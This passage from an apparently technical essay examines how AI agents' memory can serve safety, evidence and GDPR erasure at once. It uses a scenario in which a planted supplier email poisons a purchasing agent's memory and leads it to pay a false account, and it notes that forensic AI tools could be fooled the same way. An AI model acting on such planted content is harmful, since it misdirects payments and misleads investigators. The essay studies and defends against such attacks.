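These controls can be too broad. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) cites work in which withholding whole records reduced authorised use by up to 40 points. It instead restricts individual claims and keeps their original wording retrievable. In *HEAMS* (2026), rules on what an agent could store and recall raised its resistance to poisoning from 40 to 89 percent. But Lin and colleagues point out that in the study's separate disclosure tests, a recall rule that reduced leaks also made the agent share less permitted information.

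A company may have to build much of this itself. Wang and colleagues surveyed methods for tracing agents and found that memory systems commonly support writing and retrieval, but that support for handling conflicts and detecting stale entries is much less developed.

Keeping memory for accountability probably doesn't conflict with keeping it safe, because a company can hold an entry that its agent never reads. A conflict with privacy is much harder to rule out, because a person with a right to erasure can object to the company holding the entry at all, whoever reads it. Ding and colleagues found that the works they reviewed had not reconciled tamper-proof records with deletion.

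### What a separate archive leaves unresolved

Good provenance adds personal data. A label reading "from an email signed by the supplier's accounts clerk in Madrid, Day 1" identifies the employee even after someone deletes the note. Lin and colleagues partly address this with a framework in which the record of which entries came from which sources doesn't have to retain deleted text, and people with fewer privileges can see a redacted version. But any remaining audit data is still subject to the erasure policy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, does not claim that its erasure method satisfies the GDPR, partly because the remaining metadata may still identify a person.

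Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators require "functional deletion", meaning that deleted information is no longer retrievable or used in later outputs or tool calls. If "retrievable" means retrievable by the agent, a quarantined note passes this test. The company may still not comply with the GDPR, which also covers data that sits unused in an archive.

The archive can also mislead the agents that investigators use. An investigating agent that reads the preserved planted note could be fooled as the purchasing agent was. If the investigating agent has its own memory, it might save the false account number there, outside the archive. CoSAI recommends using AI to help analyse evidence, but warns that attackers may target AI forensic tools and suggests running them in isolated environments. It would also be sensible to turn off the investigating agent's persistent memory and deny the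 agent access to payment tools. The company can't easily impose these precautions on the supplier's lawyers, who will receive the same text in discovery.

### Does fear of discovery reward keeping less?

A company that expects lawsuits may have a reason not to build the archive. It may have to give an opponent anything it keeps, while routine deletion before a dispute is foreseeable generally does not breach a duty to preserve evidence. A lawyer concerned only with litigation risk might recommend deleting agent notes and logs within days, unless another rule required the company to keep them.

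No study appears to have measured whether companies actually do this with agent memory, so it remains conjecture. Microsoft says that AI systems often have minimal logging and short retention for privacy reasons, and that companies must reconcile those defaults with investigators' needs before an incident. The nearest evidence of the suspected motive is the WWE case, in which people shortened the deletion periods on their Signal chats after lawyers had told them to preserve messages. But they already had reason to expect a dispute, unlike a company that chooses an agent's retention period years in advance.

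The motive would be hard to detect, because a seven-day log looks the same whether a company chose that limit to protect its customers or itself. The incentive to delete records early also depends on whom they would help. The purchasing agent's records would help the company explain that it was the victim of a fraud. A hiring agent's notes on applicants with employment gaps would mostly help the applicants, so the company holding those notes would have more to gain from short retention.

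Ding and colleagues ran into a similar problem when designing a test of memory systems. They scored whether each system did what it should, such as recording a deletion, and whether it avoided leaks and other violations. A system with no memory met none of the 15 positive obligations but passed all 41 checks for violations. On all 92 checks combined, it scored 77 and Mem0 scored 73, so a single total would have ranked the system with no memory above Mem0. They therefore report the positive obligations separately. The pilot used one small model and doesn't show how companies behave, but the same reasoning applies to regulation. If the law penalises companies only for what they keep, they are safest keeping nothing. Positive duties, such as the AI Act's logging requirement, counter that incentive, but only for the systems they cover.

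### Days 1 to 25 under three policies

The invented company's standing policy for bad entries could be to keep everything in live memory and add corrections, to purge a bad entry and all its copies at once, or to quarantine the entry and preserve a copy that the agent can't read.

Events up to the Day 20 payment would be the same under each policy. The results differ from Day 25, when staff find the note:

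| Policy | Safety | Evidence | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything live | The agent may use the false details again, even with a correction beside them | The note survives, but the agent may reword it or merge it into a summary | The employee's name stays available to every session that can read the store |
| Purge at once | The agent can't read the note, but staff may miss summaries that repeat it | The bank still has a record of the payment, but the text that the agent saved and read is gone, and the deletion may count as spoliation | The company holds the least data, but it may have destroyed evidence that would clear the employee |
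| Quarantine with a preserved copy | The agent can't read the note if the block covers every route to it, and staff can search for other copies | The original text, its versions and the Day 1 and Day 20 sessions survive | A restricted copy remains, which the company must justify and eventually erase |

Quarantine is the best of the three here because it protects the agent at least as well as a purge and preserves what the company needs for the dispute. But the company then has to store, guard and eventually erase one more copy of the employee's data.

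The choice would be closer if staff had found the note earlier. Suppose the real supplier had warned the company on Day 10 that someone was sending false emails in its name. If everything had stayed live, the agent might still have paid the wrong account on Day 20. Either of the other policies would have prevented the payment, as long as the agent had no access to another copy of the false details. With no money lost and no lawsuit expected, the company would also have much less reason to keep the employee's name. It could keep the false account number and a description of the attack to help it recognise another attempt, and delete the rest.

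## Can one system meet the duties to keep, erase and repair?

A quarantined note preserved as evidence still names the employee in Madrid, so the company will eventually have to erase it. To meet all three duties, a system must let staff correct what the agent reads, preserve what it read earlier, and destroy personal data without damaging the surrounding records. Most of the parts exist, but nobody appears to have combined them and tested the result.

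### One note's path through the design

Suppose the invented company had rebuilt its agent's storage before Day 1. The supplier note would pass through it like this:

1. The email arrives. Software outside the agent copies its text into an activity log that the agent can't open.
2. The agent saves its note in the working memory store. The software attaches provenance, including the number of the email's log entry, and the agent can't edit it.
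3. The agent opens the note on Day 20. The log records the exact text it received.
4. If anyone rewrites the note, the store keeps only the new wording and the log keeps the old.
5. When staff find that the note is false, they move it to a quarantine area for which the agent has no login. Provenance leads them to anything else the agent made from the same email.
6. When an entry reaches its expiry date, the deletion program checks for a legal-hold flag before destroying anything. Only the legal department can set or lift the flag, and it must give a reason and a review date.

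Several published designs make a similar separation. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) keeps an agent's changeable memory apart from append-only records of its actions. It also calls for a record of everything the agent retrieves, so that investigators can establish what the agent could have known without having to rerun the model. *Eywa* (2026) saves users' messages as unchangeable evidence and checks each proposed memory against them. The false supplier note would have passed that check, because the email did contain those bank details.

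*The Log is the Agent* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It treats the append-only log as the primary record and computes the agent's memory from it, which makes every entry traceable. This can still be safe if the computed memory leaves out quarantined entries. *Springdrift* (2026) is riskier in this respect because it gives the agent tools for inspecting its own log, where it could find the false account number again.

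Staff access to the log needs limits too. The AEPD calls operational logs "shadow memory" and warns that authorised personnel could misuse them, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*.

### Erasing an entry without breaking the chain

In an ordinary hash chain, erasing an entry's text changes the entry's fingerprint, so it no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. Crypto-erasure avoids this by encrypting each entry's text (the payload) under its own key and storing the encrypted text outside the chain. The chain contains only a fingerprint of the payload and a short statement of what the agent did or was allowed to do.

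Here are three entries for the purchasing agent, with invented and shortened fingerprints:

| Entry | Readable statement | Payload fingerprint | Previous entry | Own fingerprint | Encrypted payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1: saved a note | a91c | none | 5f02 | The note, under key K1 |
| 2 | Day 20: opened a note, allowed | 30be | 5f02 | c7d8 | The text the agent received, under key K2 |
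| 3 | Day 20: made a payment, allowed | e614 | c7d8 | 19aa | The amount and account, under key K3 |

If the company destroys K1, nobody can read the note in entry 1 any more. But the entry's own fingerprint depends only on "Day 1: saved a note", a91c and the absence of a previous entry. None of these has changed, so the fingerprint is still 5f02, entry 2 still matches, and the whole chain verifies.

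But destroying K1 has not erased the note, because entry 2's payload contains the same text. The company must also destroy K2, and K3 if it needs to erase the account number. Afterwards the chain will show that the agent saved a note, opened one and made a payment, in that order, but it will not show the note's text. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that even partial audit evidence can set reliable bounds on what a system did. Here, if the log was complete, such evidence could rule out that the agent paid before opening any note.

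### Guessing an erased number

Destroying the key is not enough if someone can work out the payload from its fingerprint. Suppose a payload consists only of an eight-digit account number. Anyone with a copy of the chain can compute the fingerprints of all 100 million possible numbers and look for a match. At two million guesses a second, this takes at most 50 seconds.

Longer payloads can be just as easy to guess. If the agent always writes "New account for" followed by the supplier's name and account number, an attacker who knows the supplier only has to guess the number.

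The software can prevent this attack by adding a secret random value, called a salt, to the payload before computing the fingerprint. A 256-bit salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for an attacker to test with each account number. The software stores the salt inside the encrypted payload, so destroying the key makes both unreadable. Password databases often store salts openly, but if the salt were readable here, an attacker would again need to test only 100 million account numbers.

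While the key exists, the company can give an auditor the text and the salt, and the auditor can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the text is the original. Once the key is gone, someone who kept only a copy of the text can't prove that it matches the log without the salt.

A fingerprint published outside the company needs particular care because the company can't withdraw it. Partly for this reason, Brömme advises keeping sensitive records off any blockchain and publishing only fingerprints.

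### aiAuthZ, Agent Flight Recorder and Mandato

Three designs from 2026 apply parts of this method to agents' actions. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls and logs each decision. *Agent Flight Recorder* records tool calls with their approvals and effects. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a gateway that checks each call against a signed mandate, a machine-readable statement of what the agent may do.

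| | Kodathala's aiAuthZ | *Agent Flight Recorder* | Racioppi's Mandato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of sensitive content | Encrypts it under one master key and later clears it | Encrypts it separately, with keys derived from a master secret | Replaces selected values with fingerprints from the start |
| What stays readable | The decision and a fingerprint of the content | A fingerprint of the content, the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity | The time, the outcome, the mandate, the result of each check and the fingerprints |
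| What the author or team measured | Blocking of attacks, speed and forged receipts; the software tests also cover erasure | Speed, storage, cost, detection of tampering and searches of the log | Nothing yet |
| Workload | 15 models on eight attack scenarios, plus smaller tests | Synthetic logs of up to 10,000 events, and 38 events from five real coding runs | A plan for synthetic and replayed calls |

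The measurements mostly cover speed, blocking dangerous calls and detecting tampering, and these results don't show whether erased content stays erased. aiAuthZ stopped every dangerous call that the 15 models attempted in the main test, and took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide. Agent Flight Recorder added about 48 microseconds per event and detected every alteration that the team made at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. Its hash chain alone missed a change to the final entry, because no later entry exists to expose it.

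Kodathala states that erasure of a person's data and "an unbroken audit history therefore coexist". This is true of the chain, because the fingerprints don't depend on the encrypted text. But aiAuthZ erases a record by clearing its encrypted text from the database. It keeps a master key instead of destroying a separate key for each record, so anyone with the master key could read an old backup. The live database file might also retain traces. aiAuthZ uses SQLite by default, and when Ameur and colleagues deleted 35 secrets from an unencrypted SQLite store, all 35 remained in the file's unused space. In aiAuthZ such leftovers would be encrypted, but the key to them would still exist.

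The fingerprints could also reveal erased messages. Kodathala describes a plain fingerprint of each message and mentions no secret random value, so an attacker could guess a short or predictable message after its erasure and check the guess against the fingerprint. Mandato's description doesn't mention a secret random value either, and its log could make guessing easier. If the mandate allows payments to 12 named suppliers and the log shows that a payment passed the supplier check, an attacker has only 12 names to try.

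*Agent Flight Recorder* is more cautious. It presents key destruction as an operational mechanism whose legal effect depends partly on jurisdiction and retention policy, so it does not claim to satisfy the GDPR. It also points out that deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the key for the whole batch survives, because the system computes each event's key from the batch key. Batch keys have the same problem, because the system computes them from a master secret. Unless the company also replaces that secret, it can recreate the batch key it destroyed.

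Ameur and colleagues' method for agent memory avoids this problem. Their store keeps a tree of secrets from which it can compute every key. To forget one entry, it deletes the secrets on the path to that entry's key and keeps those on the side branches, which are enough to compute all the other keys. Forgetting an entry in a store of a million items took about nine milliseconds.

### What regulators say about destroying a key

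The GDPR doesn't mention key destruction. The closest official treatment is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, which the board adopted in final form on July 7, 2026. Part of the guidance excludes chains that a single organisation runs for itself, as the invented company would, although the EDPB says the guidance's protective measures could be useful for any blockchain. Data is also easier to erase from a private log than from a public blockchain, so the guidance applies mainly by analogy.

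The EDPB accepts that deleting the key makes encrypted data unintelligible, as long as the key has not leaked and nobody has broken the algorithm. It tells organisations to plan for the algorithm being broken, including by quantum computers. It also considers encrypted personal data to be personal data still, and likewise a hash of that data, even a salted one. After an erasure request, whatever remains must be "effectively rendered anonymous", meaning that nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used.

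Key destruction can therefore be part of a lawful erasure, but the EDPB has not approved it as sufficient on its own. Some commenters on the draft asked the board to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) classed these requests as misinterpretations of the draft and did not adopt them. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final text for not explaining when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous, particularly after a recent ruling by the EU's highest court, *EDPS v Single Resolution Board*.

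The EDPB's position supports the caution in *Agent Flight Recorder* rather than Kodathala's broader claim. It also suggests that the operator of a private log should both destroy the key and delete the encrypted payload. Destroying the key covers backups and leftover traces that deletion misses, while deleting the payload protects against a key that has already leaked or an encryption algorithm that is later broken.

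### Entries about two people, and keys under a hold

Suppose another note reads: "Clerk in Madrid says our buyer approved the new account by phone." The clerk asks for erasure, but the buyer, who denies the call, wants the note kept. If the whole note is encrypted under one key, the company can only keep all of it or erase all of it by destroying the key. The company could encrypt the clerk's and the buyer's details under separate keys, but destroying the clerk's key would leave a claim about the buyer with no way to find out who made it. The sentence is information about both people, and no arrangement of keys can separate the clerk's information from the buyer's. Someone has to decide whether an exception to erasure applies, such as the one for legal claims.

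A legal hold has to cover the decryption keys as well as the encrypted text. If it covers only the text and a routine program deletes the key on schedule, the company loses the evidence even though it still has the file.

When one key covers several entries, the duties to keep and erase can conflict. Agent Flight Recorder's main tests put 100 events in each batch. If one of those events is under a hold and the company must erase another, it has to use a new key to re-encrypt everything it needs to keep before it destroys the batch key. Handing over a batch key in discovery would also let the other side read all 100 events, so the company should produce keys for individual events, or decrypted copies.

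Ameur and colleagues' method has a similar problem because it makes both an erased message and everything derived from it unreadable. If a lawyer has put a hold on a derived entry, erasing the message would destroy evidence. The company would first have to find the held entries and save them under separate keys.

This could happen often. When the team added the method to mem0 and asked it to forget two of six messages, only one of the 11 memories remained readable. Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory, so nearly every memory counted as derived from a forgotten message.

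### Backups, vendor copies and metadata

Backups are the best argument for crypto-erasure. A company may be unable to remove one note from last month's backup, but it can make that note unreadable by destroying the key. This works only if the backup doesn't also contain the key. Ameur and colleagues' security proof assumes that the attacker never obtained the secrets the store held before the deletion, and they suggest keeping those secrets in dedicated security hardware.

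The company can't safely keep just one copy of its keys either, because a hardware failure would destroy every record under a hold. It could keep key backups for, say, seven days. An erasure would then take seven days to complete, and the company should tell the person so.

Destroying the company's encryption key leaves any copy held by the model provider readable. The model can't work on encrypted text, so the provider receives each note in readable form whenever the agent uses it. If the provider stores the session, the company must delete that copy through the provider's tools or wait until the retention period ends. Zero data retention, where available, avoids most of this problem. Opponents in a lawsuit and their experts may also have copies, and only a protective order or an agreement can require them to delete those.

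Metadata is the hardest of these problems. Suppose the company has destroyed the note's key, but the chain still shows that the agent saved a note at 09:14 on Day 1. If the company has an email that arrived from the employee's address at 09:13, it can easily connect the two. The log entry probably remains personal data for as long as the company keeps the email, which may be six years under Spain's Commercial Code.

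A careless file name, such as "madrid-clerk-new-account", still reveals much of a note after its text has been erased. aiAuthZ logs a reason for each refusal, which can include the path, and therefore the name, of the file the agent tried to open. Even Ameur and colleagues' store leaves visible each erased entry's size, its creation time and the number of other entries the agent made from it.

The design can reduce the problem by using random identifiers in the chain and keeping a separate, erasable table that links them to suppliers and files. The EDPB describes a similar approach, in which changing data outside the chain leaves an entry that has "lost all its semantics" and serves only to verify the others. However, an investigator can learn little from an entry once it no longer contains any information about a person.

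### Days 25, 40 and 60

On Day 25, the duties to repair and preserve don't conflict. Staff quarantine the note and use its provenance to find two summaries that repeat the false account number. They replace the summaries, and the agent can work safely again the same day. The company's lawyer sets the legal-hold flag on the relevant log entries and their keys.

The employee's request on Day 40 does create a conflict. Under the exception for legal claims, the company keeps the held entries instead of erasing them, and moves their keys to a store that only the people handling the dispute can use. This limits who can read the employee's data, but the company still has it.

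The agent had also saved a note of the employee's holiday dates, which seem to have nothing to do with the payment. The company destroys that note's keys and deletes its payloads. It tells the employee what it has erased, what it is keeping, and that the log will still show when the agent saved and used notes.

On Day 60 the supplier sues. The company discloses the false note with its random value, and the supplier's expert confirms that it matches a fingerprint the company lodged with an outside timestamping service on Day 20. The lawyers then argue about who sent the email. The erased note might have shown that the employee was on holiday on Day 1, which would make an impostor more likely. In this case erasure has overridden preservation. The chain proves that a note existed, but nobody can recover its text from the company's log.

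In this case the loss probably does little harm, because the supplier should have its own record of its employee's holidays. But the company could not have relied on that on Day 40. The design let the company erase one note without disturbing the others, but the company still had to predict which notes would matter in the lawsuit.

When the company no longer has any duty to keep the records, it destroys the other keys. After that, the log can show that the agent opened a note before it paid $48,000, but not what the note contained.
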